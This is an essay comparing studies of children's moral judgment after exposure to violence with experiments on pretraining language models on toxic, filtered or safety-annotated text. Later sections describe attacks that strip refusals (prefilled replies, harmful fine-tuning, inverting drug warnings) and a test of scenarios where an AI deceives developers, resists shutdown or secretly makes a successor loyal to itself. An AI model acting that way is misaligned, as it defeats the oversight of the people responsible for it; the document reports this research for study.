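Some parents beat their children, and some children grow up where armed groups kill their neighbours. Psychologists can treat a comparison between these children and others as a natural experiment on heavy exposure to wrongdoing. Nobody assigned the children at random, so the groups usually differ in other ways too. The comparison children have also encountered ordinary wrongdoing, so these studies cannot show what would happen without any exposure.

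One plausible hypothesis is that heavy exposure does not change a child's basic judgments, such as that hitting and stealing are wrong, but makes the child accept more exceptions and behave worse. Each of these three claims could be true without the others.

### What maltreated children judge to be wrong

A child whose parents hit her does not seem to conclude that hitting is fairly normal, though we would expect her to if children learned right and wrong simply by noticing what people do. In 1984 the psychologist Judith Smetana and two colleagues found that abused and neglected preschoolers distinguished moral breaches from conventional ones much as other preschoolers did.

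Smetana, Daddis and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Provocation on Maltreated and Nonmaltreated Preschoolers' Understanding of Moral Transgressions*, tested whether children judge a wrong less harshly when the victim provoked it. They described six wrongs, each in a provoked and an unprovoked version, to 17 physically abused children, 19 neglected children and 19 similar children with no history of maltreatment. All the groups judged the provoked acts less serious and less deserving of punishment, and the maltreated children's ratings did not differ from the others'. The maltreated children differed only in the emotions they associated with the acts, and these differences were not the same for abused and neglected children.

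These ratings fit the first part of the hypothesis and count against the second. But with groups this small, only a large difference was likely to show up, and preschoolers have had just a few years to learn bad exceptions.

Older children provide a possible counterexample to the first part. Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018), in *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, found that adolescents living in institutions judged accidental harm more harshly than their peers did. Taking account of intention is a fairly basic part of moral judgment, so something basic does seem to have changed, with these adolescents less willing to excuse accidents. But life in an institution differs from life with a violent parent, and the cause may be something that institutions fail to provide.

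### How maltreated children behave and feel

Abused children differ from other children more clearly in conduct than in moral judgment. *Resilience in Physically Abused Children* summarises earlier studies in which physically maltreated children were more aggressive than other children, according to the children themselves, their caregivers and their teachers. The teachers' agreement matters because a parent who hits a child has a motive to describe the child as difficult, and a teacher usually doesn't. In some studies, the difference remained after researchers controlled for other maltreatment and other violence in the child's life. The paper also cites research in which delinquency was 47% more common among maltreated children.

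Amy Koenig, Dante Cicchetti and Fred Rogosch tested honesty in a 2004 study of five-year-olds from poor families. Compared with children who had not been maltreated, physically abused children stole more and neglected children cheated more. Together with Smetana's results, this suggests that a child can know stealing is wrong and still steal, although the two teams studied different children.

The psychologist Seth Pollak thinks physically abused children have learned from volatile parents that rewards are rare and unpredictable while punishment is always close, as Science News reports in *Physically abused kids learn to fail at social rules for success*. His explanation doesn't involve moral beliefs. A boy who expects a slap whether or not he shares his toys has little reason to share them. On this account, part of the damage is that he has been punished often but has learned very little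 from it about which of his acts were wrong.

In *Getting less than their fair share* (Keil, Perren and Schlesier-Michel, 2018), maltreated 9- to 16-year-olds contributed more than their peers in a public goods game, in which players choose how much of their own money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Keil and colleagues suggest that giving more may reduce hostility when children first meet but also let others exploit them. If so, the maltreated children gave more for reasons that have little to do with fairness, and a researcher who measured only contributions would mistake this for moral competence.

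Berzenski and Yates (2022), in *The development of empathy in child maltreatment contexts*, followed a varied community sample of 250 children from the age of four. Physical abuse and exposure to violence between caregivers before age six predicted more empathy at eight, while emotional abuse and neglect predicted less, after controlling for empathy at six. The researchers had expected every kind of maltreatment to predict less empathy.

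These findings are weak evidence that seeing people get hurt teaches children to care. The effects were small, with positive and negative coefficients between 0.13 and 0.17 in size, where 1 would be a perfect association. The empathy ratings may also be unreliable because they came from caregivers. A child who lives with a violent adult has good reason to watch that adult's mood and offer comfort early, and a parent might well describe this wariness as empathy.

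The link between physical abuse and empathy was also weaker in children who portrayed mothers more negatively when they completed unfinished stories. What a child learns from being hit may depend on the rest of the relationship. Neglect also suggests that the wider relationship matters, since it consists mostly of things that adults fail to do. A neglected child may see no more hitting than other children do, but miss the conversations in which parents explain why somebody is crying.

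### Theft, need and revenge in Colombia

The most detailed study of moral judgment among young people exposed to violence comes from Usme, a very poor district of Bogotá where many families settled after armed groups drove them from their homes. For *Moral Development in a Violent Society*, Posada and Wainryb (2008) interviewed 96 displaced young people there, half aged 6 to 9 and half aged 13 to 16. Of the participants, 92% had heard gunfire nearby, 48% had found a dead body and 30% had seen someone killed.

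All the children said that stealing and hurting people were wrong, and would still be wrong if the law allowed them. About 99% said these acts would also be wrong in a country where they were common. They mostly objected to theft because it is unfair and to violence because it hurts people, much as children in peaceful places do. A learner who assumed that common acts are permitted would have reached a different conclusion in Usme, so these children evidently learned from something else, perhaps from the victims.

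The researchers then told each child three stories about a young person who sees a stranger with a good bike, jacket or stereo on an empty street. In the first story, the character just wants the item. In the second, he needs it, for example because a bike would let him deliver newspapers and feed his younger siblings. In the third, the stranger is one of the people who hurt the character's father and brother and forced the family to move.

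| Answers | Wants it | Needs it | Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the character to steal | 45% | 85% | 57% |
| Expected him to attack the stranger | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Judged the theft wrong | 99% | 98% | 71% |
| Judged a violent robbery wrong | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Expected the culprit to feel some guilt or shame | 72% | 68% | 46% |

Posada and Wainryb had predicted that more children would approve of stealing to survive, but none did, even though most thought the character would steal. Many said or implied that they would do the same in his place. The children seem to have separated what people do from what people ought to do. This is realistic in Usme, but a child who expects everyone to steal may find it hard to trust anyone, including herself.

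Revenge was an exception. About a fifth of the children approved outright of robbing the enemy, with or without violence, and a few more gave mixed answers. Even those who disapproved were less likely to mention fairness or the victim's welfare, and more likely to mention punishment or retaliation. The researchers classed punishment and retaliation as non-moral reasons, which may be too harsh. In one of their examples, a child objected that "those people" could come back and hurt the boy's family again. That is partly a concern for the welfare of others, though not for the man being robbed.

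It is unclear whether violence created this exception, because the study had no comparison group of its own. Posada and Wainryb relied instead on American research in which most children over eight disapproved of revenge unless they were aggressive themselves. But ordinary children make exceptions too. Smetana and Ball (2017), in *Young Children's Moral Judgments, Justifications, and Emotion Attributions in Peer Relationship Contexts*, found that 160 children aged four to nine judged wrongs against bullies more acceptable than wrongs against friends. A man who helped to destroy a boy's family has done something much worse than a playground bully has, so American children might also approve of robbing him.

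Alicia Ardila-Rey, Melanie Killen and Alaina Brenick later made a better comparison by interviewing displaced Colombian children and others who had seen little violence. The great majority in both groups thought it wrong to hit or to refuse to share toys, but the displaced children were more willing to accept harming someone who had provoked them. This is the clearest support for the idea that exposure to violence leads children to accept more exceptions to moral rules, though it concerns only provocation. Children in both groups still thought the two sides could make up.

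The teenagers in Usme had been exposed to more kinds of violence than the younger children, an average of 8.4 against 6.2. In the revenge story, 38% of the teenagers expected an attack, compared with 18% of the younger children. The teenagers also approved of revenge more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because they were seven years older, the study can't separate the effect of exposure from that of age.

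### Excuses and aggression

Expecting an avenger to feel no guilt could affect how a child behaves. At about six or seven, most children begin to expect wrongdoers to feel bad. *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a review of research on positive emotion and antisocial behaviour, cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, which found that the feelings children attribute to people who do right or wrong are linked to the children's own antisocial behaviour. In Usme, however, the young people who expected a happy avenger usually expected an ordinary thief to feel guilty. Researchers elsewhere have mostly worried about children who expect wrongdoers in general to be happy, and the young people in Usme may not carry the same risk.

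*Moral disengagement*, a term from Albert Bandura's later work, means keeping a moral standard but excusing oneself from it in a particular case, for instance by deciding that the victim deserves it. Some of the children who approved of revenge reasoned this way. *Confirmatory factor analysis of the Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale*, a study of young people in the justice system, cites research that strongly associates the habit with aggression and delinquency. The association does not show which comes first, because a boy who has already robbed someone has a motive to decide that the victim deserved it. It also does not show how far exposure to violence produces such excuses.

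If exposure to violence only made children more willing to excuse revenge, it should make them hit back more often but not start fights to get something. Evidence from Bogotá suggests that it does both. *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience* cites a study of 1,235 children and adolescents there, in which exposure to community violence was associated with more reactive aggression (responding to provocation) and more proactive aggression (using aggression to get something). Yet nearly every child in Usme condemned robbing a stranger out of desire. So either the aggressive children in Bogotá judge differently from those in Usme, or violence affects children's conduct without changing their judgment, for example through habit or the sense Pollak describes that behaving well isn't rewarded.

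### Children whom distress does not move

A few children seem to encounter as much wrongdoing as other children but respond to it differently. The psychologist James Blair based an account of psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by a lack of remorse and concern for others, on this possibility. He noted that many animals stop attacking when an opponent shows submission, and proposed that human distress has a similar effect. When a typical child makes another child cry, the crying is unpleasant to him and interrupts what he is doing. After this happens enough times, the thought of the act becomes unpleasant too. A child who isn't troubled by crying would not learn to find the act unpleasant, however many victims he saw.

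Blair predicted that psychopaths would fail to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, and in 1995 he reported that psychopathic offenders distinguished them less than other offenders did. Researchers have found similar results in children with *callous-unemotional traits*, meaning little guilt, little empathy and shallow emotion. According to *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions*, these children say that hitting someone is as acceptable as leaving the classroom if an authority gives permission.

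The adults in Blair's study made the opposite mistake, tending to say that breaking even a conventional rule would be wrong if it were allowed. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed. He may be right, but if a theory can explain errors in both directions, either error is weaker evidence for it. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl reduced the incentive to call everything wrong by telling prisoners in advance that half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores then sorted the acts about as well as the other prisoners did.

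*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) also raises doubts about the test. The researchers asked people about harms outside the playground, such as an officer whipping a drunken sailor. Many thought the whipping was acceptable in an age when it was normal practice. If ordinary people let custom or authority excuse some serious harms, a psychopath who does so may not have a special defect of judgment.

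This disagreement matters little for the question of exposure. Suppose a callous boy attends the same nursery as Leo. He sees Ben cry over the truck and hears the teacher explain why. If Blair is right, the boy never comes to see snatching as more than a breach of the rules, whereas if the critics are right, he learns that it is wrong but the knowledge doesn't restrain him. In both cases he lacks part of moral competence, even though he has seen the same wrongdoing as Leo, marked as wrong in the same way. Exposure is therefore not sufficient for moral competence, at least if callous children meet as much ordinary wrongdoing as their classmates.

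That condition is hard to check because callousness has several origins. *Morality in middle childhood* lists heredity, a fearless temperament, attachment and parenting among them. It also raises the possibility that some children become emotionally detached to cope with a harsh environment. In those children, heavy exposure might itself have destroyed the response they needed to learn from it.

### Poverty, caregiving and heredity

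Children who grow up with violence usually face other hardships too. Many of the young people in Usme lived without their parents, and the water supply failed for days at a time during the interviews. Their approval of revenge could come as much from losing a father as from seeing strangers shot. Koenig, Cicchetti and Rogosch partly addressed this problem by drawing both their groups from poor families, but their comparison cannot separate the effects of being hit from the effects of everything else a violent parent does badly.

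Heredity is harder to rule out. A hot-tempered father may beat his son and also pass on his temper, so the boy might have been aggressive even without the beatings. Controlling for poverty or neighbourhood violence doesn't solve this problem. Researchers would need to compare twins whose parents treated them differently, or study children raised from birth by gentle adoptive parents.

Much of the evidence also depends on what people report. The young people in Usme reported their own exposure, and someone who thinks about revenge every day may remember more of the violence. Berzenski and Yates added children's reports of maltreatment but relied heavily on caregivers' accounts. A mother who hides her own neglect may also overrate her child's empathy. Her child would then be recorded as both well cared for and highly empathetic, which would make neglect look more harmful to empathy than it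 is.

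## Models pretrained with and without harmful text

Researchers can't control everything a child hears, but they can train several copies of a language model from scratch and vary only the training text. This takes a lot of computing power, so most of the experiments use models with one or two billion *parameters* (the adjustable connection strengths inside the network), far fewer than leading commercial models have. The experiments also measure only a few things, mainly whether a model writes offensive text, recognises it or refuses harmful requests.

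### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, because developers were choosing training text largely by intuition. To test the effect of filtering, they scored documents with the Perspective API, a program trained on comments from online forums. It estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a model on the rest.

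The strictest toxicity filter kept 61% of C4, a large collection of web pages. Averaged over three tests, a model trained on the filtered pages produced toxic text about 52% less often than one trained on all of C4, but it scored about 5% lower at identifying toxic text. On a set of hateful messages designed to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On Toxigen, a collection of statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 instead raised identification scores by 1.4% and toxic output by 15.6%.

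All the models were trained on labelled examples of toxic text before the identification tests, so this short training did not fully make up for what the strict filter had removed. This looks like the weakness Plato accepted in well-raised young people, who behave well but are slow to spot a cheat.

Training on less text can't fully explain the filtered model's weaker identification. Its scores on ordinary question-answering did fall, by 2.7% on average, but another filter, which removed more than half of C4 for being badly written or uninformative, raised identification by 1.8%. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a cleaner control, though for social bias rather than identification. Deleting every toxic sentence from a small corpus reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias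 less.

Toxicity filters also remove text that isn't abusive. In a second collection, Longpre and colleagues found that books contained more profane and sexual language than most other sources, and that leaving books out reduced toxic output by 6.2% and toxicity identification by 1.3%. A villain's foul language raises a passage's toxicity score even if the novelist condemns him on the next page.

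Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers should worry more about a model's ability to identify toxic text than about its toxic output, since they could curb the output after pretraining. If that is right, a model pretrained on more toxic text might even end up less toxic.

### Adding posts from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* using Olmo-1B, an openly documented model with about a billion parameters. They trained versions in which posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training text. They kept the amount of clean text, which came from the C4 dataset, the same in every version.

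Li, Chen and colleagues expected the 4chan posts to help because of how networks store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a network has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the *entanglement* of a concept as the largest overlap between its direction and any other concept's. Overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two directions, so 0 means they are perpendicular and 1 means they lie along the same line.

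Suppose a network has only two dimensions and stores toxicity, medicine and sport as three lines. If the lines are evenly spaced, they lie 60° apart and each concept has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. Pushing the network's activity one unit away from toxicity then also moves it half a unit along the medicine line, and the model may start to write worse about medicine. If medicine and sport instead lie only 20° apart, and toxicity lies 80° from both, the entanglement of toxicity falls to cos 80°, or about 0.17, so the same push does much less damage. But medicine and sport now have an entanglement of cos 20°, or about 0.94, and are hard to tell apart.

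In a toy network that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, patterns that were rare in training were more entangled than common ones, and the difference shrank as the researchers made the rare patterns more frequent. If toxicity works the same way, a filter that makes toxic text rare in the training data also makes toxicity harder to remove from the model without disturbing what else it has learned.

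The evidence from the Olmo models is less direct. Li, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless text using the activity of a single part of the network. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, and more parts of the network supported very accurate probes. Toxicity was therefore easier to detect from the network's activity, but an accurate probe can still use a direction in that activity that overlaps with other concepts.

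The researchers then *steered* each model by shifting the activity of 30 of its components away from toxicity as it wrote. They had found the directions for these shifts using labelled examples. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of Toxigen prompts, from 0 to 100. It also shows each model's error in predicting ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages its general command of language.

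| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, clean model | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan posts made the model worse. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the clean model, with almost the same increase in error. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's error more than the clean model's, so comparing them at the same steering strength is slightly unfair. But the 4chan model was still less toxic when we account for error. Its toxicity fell to 16.3 at an error of 2.65, while the clean model's was still 19.8 at an error of 2.88.

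Above 10% 4chan text, the toxicity of the steered models rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The benefit of the 4chan text also depended on the method of correction. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, the clean model scored 38.9 and the 10% model 27.5, with nearly equal prediction errors (2.71 and 2.73). After ordinary fine-tuning on sample conversations, the two models scored nearly the same (39.3 and 37.6).

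In these experiments, unlabeled examples of wrongdoing did harm on their own but became useful once researchers added labels or preferences to distinguish them from other text. But steering is weak evidence of moral competence, because the researchers restrain the model from outside by altering its activity as it writes. The preference-training result is better evidence because that training changed the model itself.

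### Deleting, rewriting and refusing

Maini and colleagues, who rewrote the page about the Duluth lynching, compared several ways of treating harmful web pages in the pretraining data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their main measure was the *attack success rate*, the share of a test's harmful requests that a model carries out. They post-trained all the models in much the same way, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems before testing them. Further training on almost anything, even harmless mathematics, tends to weaken a model's refusals, so this step shows how well the refusals last.

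| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages plus rewritten pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education articles | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning labels, with a way of generating text that uses them | 8.4% |

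The model trained on only the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never exposed to unsafe patterns fails to learn how to respond to them. They may be right, but the filter also removed texts that condemned violence, and losing those may have done more damage than losing the depictions of wrongdoing. The third row fits this reading. Compared with training on the score-0 pages alone, adding the harmful pages unaltered lowered the rate by 5.0 points, while adding rewritten pages that explained the harm lowered it by 10.2 points.

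The refusal dialogues are harder to interpret because they closely resemble the test, in which someone makes a harmful request and the model should decline, so the improvement may be mostly practice. By Maini and colleagues' own figures, the dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points and the moral education articles by 5.1, yet the researchers credit the articles with the largest gain. The articles were also reworked from the refusal dialogues. No model read extra text about decent conduct in which nobody did or asked for anything wrong, so we can't tell whether the wrongdoing in the added text mattered. The experiment with the George Washington story has the same gap.

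A model that refused everything would get a perfect attack success rate of zero, so Maini and colleagues also tested the models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The models with the added safety text were no less helpful than the standard one.

### When the safety text arrives

Plato's argument about first impressions supported delaying contact with wrongdoing rather than preventing it forever. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar delay, using the same added texts as Maini and colleagues. Several researchers worked on both studies. Each model was trained on 600 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Three models were given a mixture that included the rewritten pages and refusals, one from the start of training, one after 20% of it and one after 60%. The two later starters had only safe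 text until then, and a fourth model had only safe text throughout.

The best starting point depended on the *decoding* method, the procedure that turns a model's predictions into text. Ordinary top-*k* sampling picks each token at random from the *k* most likely ones, here ten. With this method, the base models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the safe-only model was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at about 20% worked best.

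The other method, SafeBeam, uses the warning labels that Maini and colleagues scattered through unsafe passages. It keeps ten possible continuations going at once, checks the model's probability that a warning label comes next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. This works only if the model has learned which kinds of text get the label, and a model that saw labels from the start of training has had the most practice. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best for the base models and after mathematics fine-tuning. Top-*k* sampling doesn't use the label's probability to discard continuations, so learning the label well helps only if it also changes the probabilities of ordinary words.

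Sam and colleagues suggest that, for ordinary sampling, a model benefits from learning language and general facts first, because the safety lessons can then build on a stable base. They haven't tested this explanation. Using probes, they found that the models that started the safety lessons earliest separated safe from unsafe text most cleanly in their internal activity, but these were not the safest models under ordinary sampling. Recognizing unsafe text doesn't seem to guarantee that a model behaves safely, much as children can know that stealing is wrong and steal anyway.

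The timing of the switch is also confounded with the amount of the mixture. The model that switched at once trained on 600 billion tokens of it, while the others trained on 480 billion, 240 billion and none. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing must matter as well. This doesn't follow, because in the 4chan experiment a middling amount gave the best result with no change in timing, and the same could have happened here.

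In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly trained model with a billion parameters and finished pretraining copies of it on equal amounts of text (500 million tokens) from different sources. They trained one copy on ordinary web pages and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. After identical fine-tuning on sample conversations, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training for general helpfulness then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-page copy and by 24.0 in the other. Lu and colleagues also trained two more copies on both texts in opposite orders, and the safety text protected refusals only when it came last.

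So timing can matter when the amount is fixed, but "late" here means just before post-training, so this doesn't show whether to start at 20% or 60%.

Lu and colleagues also trained one copy of the model on text about how models ought to behave, drawn from sources such as published rules for AI systems and surveys of people's values. That copy gained little or no protection, although *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found lasting effects from other text about AI conduct. Of all these experiments, Lu and colleagues' comes closest to comparing stated principles with marked examples of wrongdoing. The examples gave more protection, but they also resembled the test much more closely than the principles did, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

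### Harmful answers from harmless text

Even a perfect filter might not produce a model that gives no harmful answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, showed this with an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which they controlled every sentence that a small model read. They treated a sentence as harmful only if it went from a bad outcome to a drug that would cause it. Warnings about side effects were allowed. A model can work around the filter as follows:

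1. It reads that drug B leads to heart failure, which is an ordinary warning.
2. It reads that drug A leads to lower blood pressure, and elsewhere that drug A is a way to get lower blood pressure. From many such pairs, it learns to turn a statement around.
3. Someone asks how to give a person heart failure. The model turns the warning around and names drug B.

The filtered model refused direct requests after post-training. But it gave harmful answers in 30.6% of tests when an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

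*No Safe Dose* (2026) found something similar in image generators. Those trained only on pictures that had passed a safety filter still produced unsafe images 15.3% of the time, or 23.1% when the training pictures came from the real web.

In the drug world, rewriting did worse than deleting, producing harmful answers 43.0% and 62.0% of the time on the same two tests. The rewritten sentences described the outcome as dangerous, but a condemnation of poisoning can still identify the poison. Similarly, children learned the attacker's moves from Bandura's film despite the scolding in it. This may also explain why rewriting worked better for Maini and colleagues, since a reader learns no dangerous technique from a conversation about why lynching was wrong.

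The filtered model's knowledge does not seem to be a moral defect. Pharmacists need to know which drugs can stop a heart, but they must also be unwilling to help a poisoner. Filtering text does not give a model that unwillingness. It may be better suited to keeping dangerous know-how out of a model, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the method seems to limit broad domains of knowledge more effectively than narrow behaviours.

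Li, Tang and colleagues propose safety reflection pretraining instead. They split each document into short passages and insert a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. They end the text after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. During post-training, the model learns to apply the same checks to its own answers. In the drug world, the method reduced harmful answers to 7.6% and 2.2% and kept accuracy on harmless questions at 75.0%.

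That model was pretrained on the same drug sentences as the filtered model, with verdicts added, so its advantage can't have come from more harmful text in pretraining. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model does not need harmful pretraining text to behave well, although this model's post-training did include harmful requests answered with refusals.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages with verdicts throughout. It caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned to give verdicts only in post-training, but it raised slightly more false alarms. After an attack that fine-tuned it on harmful answers, it carried out only 7.0% of harmful requests, compared with more than 75% for the model that Maini and colleagues had released.

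The protection relied on the developer keeping some control. In the test that produced the 7.0% rate, the developer mixed a few of the original training examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without those two measures, the rate was 79.5%. The model had learned a useful self-checking behavior, but anyone with full access to the model could remove it with further training.

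### What toxicity and refusal scores measure

The Perspective API responds mostly to hostile or obscene wording. It would probably give a low score to a polite letter that defrauds a widow of her savings, and it might give a high score to a court report that quotes a racist threat. The identification tests therefore measure only a small part of the ability to recognise what is morally at stake. A model could do very well on them and still fail to judge correctly whether Leo may take back a toy he lent.

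Refusal tests measure conduct, but only in situations where the right thing to do is to decline. They don't test whether a model keeps a promise, helps someone who is hurt or divides something fairly. A model can also refuse for poor reasons, such as a request containing the word "bomb". Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared near the beginning. A separate classifier agreed at least 97% of the time, so the count was accurate, but it doesn't explain why the model refused.

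None of the main results depends on the quality of a model's moral reasons. Maini and colleagues write that their best model "begins to internalize principles", but an attack success rate cannot show this. A better test would give the filtered and unfiltered models short stories without morally loaded language, like those Kilov and colleagues wrote, and ask what matters in each. However, models with a billion parameters might be too weak to answer, whatever text they were trained on.

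The scores also provide little evidence about whether exposure is *necessary*, because all of these models had some. Classifiers miss some harmful pages, and post-training usually includes harmful requests paired with refusals. The experiments compare models that differ in how much harmful text they were trained on and how early.

### From small models to large ones

Developers still have to decide whether to include harmful text when they pretrain the models they release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists two parts of the developer's safety work, filtering harmful content out of the pretraining text and special post-training. Experiments on small models may be a poor guide to such decisions.

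The training text that works best for a small model may not work best for a larger one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of raw web text with five filtered versions of it. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the raw text than on four of the filtered versions, even after very long training. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw text than on any filtered version. The filters targeted junk rather than wrongdoing, and the researchers measured prediction error rather than safety, so the results do not show that large models should be trained on harmful text.

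The theory of entanglement gives a reason to expect toxic text to help less as networks grow. If a network stores *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, with *N* larger than *M*, their average entanglement cannot fall below √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). For three concepts on a sheet of paper, this limit is 0.5, the value for the evenly spaced lines. With ten concepts per dimension, it is 0.48 in a network with four dimensions but only 0.03 in one with 1,024. Real networks may stay well above the limit, and larger ones may store more concepts per dimension, but larger networks have more room to represent toxicity separately from medicine.

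Large models are also trained on so much text that plenty of harmful text may remain after filtering. If one token in every thousand of a ten-trillion-token corpus were harmful text that the filter missed, ten billion harmful tokens would remain. That is several times the amount of 4chan text in Li, Chen and colleagues' 10% mixture. Nobody has shown whether the absolute amount of harmful text matters more than its share, but if it does, a large model trained on carefully filtered data may already have been trained on as much harmful text as helped the small one.

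The share does seem to matter for safety text added late in training. When Lu and colleagues used the same 500 million tokens on a model already trained on about four trillion, the protection almost disappeared. A developer would presumably need far more safety text to get the effect in a commercial model.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested their method on models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and adding verdicts during pretraining helped at every size. But models that learned to give verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size, which suggests that larger models can learn to recognise harm from fewer marked examples. The researchers think it might be enough to add verdicts to only the later part of a large model's pretraining text.

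## Models trained on stories of good and bad AI conduct

The harmful text in those experiments was mostly about people. Models are also trained on text about AI systems, which may influence them more directly, because post-training turns a model into an AI assistant. To predict what an AI assistant would do, the model can draw on all the training text about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on their makers. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, compares this to parents telling their toddlers about every bad decision in history and very little else.

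An AI is *misaligned* if it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is misalignment that a model learns from text about misaligned AIs.

### Four models and a two-option test

*Alignment Pretraining* reports the first controlled test of this idea. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, a blocklist removed nearly everything about AI, which was about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two got ordinary web text plus documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these models got documents in which AIs behave badly in high-stakes situations, and the other got documents in which they behave well. The documents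 take forms such as research papers, news articles and film plots.

The test consists of 4,174 questions, each a short scenario with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option always offers the AI some advantage, such as more power or a longer life. The added documents cover the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 come from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them.

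The table shows how often the models chose the bad option. It includes a fifth model, which was trained on the bad-AI documents only during midtraining. The last column gives results after post-training, when each model was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
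| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good-AI documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The bad-AI documents had little effect on the base model when they were spread throughout training. But guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for good conduct to begin with.

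Filtering also helped. This blocklist removed only text about AI, whereas Maini and colleagues removed text about all kinds of wrongdoing when they trained a model on only the safest web pages, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The filtered model's training text could still include human liars and tyrants, so its better score doesn't show that a model can do without examples of wrongdoing. The blocklist was also crude, and removed text such as a news report about a public hearing on the ethics of military AI. The improvement could have come from removing AI villains or from removing discussion of AI in general.

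GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Most of the questions therefore have a recognisable right answer, though a model that can recognise it may not choose it. The prompts for the small base models began by stating that the model was an AI, so the answers probably reflect predictions of how an AI would behave more than judgements about what is right. A few questions are also debatable. In one, the answer scored as misaligned is to obey an order to keep the AI's instructions secret from a suspicious user.

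### A reversal after post-training

Post-training changed how the models ranked. The model whose training had included documents about bad AI conduct throughout fell from 51% to 21%, below the 34% of the model trained on ordinary web text.

The researchers tentatively suggest that early exposure to bad conduct makes it easier for post-training to correct, as Li, Chen and colleagues found for toxic text. They may be right, but it is unclear what corrected the model's conduct. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about users who ask for something harmful, not about AIs that deceive people or seek power. The model's rate of bad choices had also fallen substantially before post-training, early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad-AI documents at the same rate as before. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

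Chance could also explain part of the reversal. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, at a cost of about $35,000 each. Their error margins measure how much the answers varied with the wording of the questions, but not how much a second model trained the same way would have differed.

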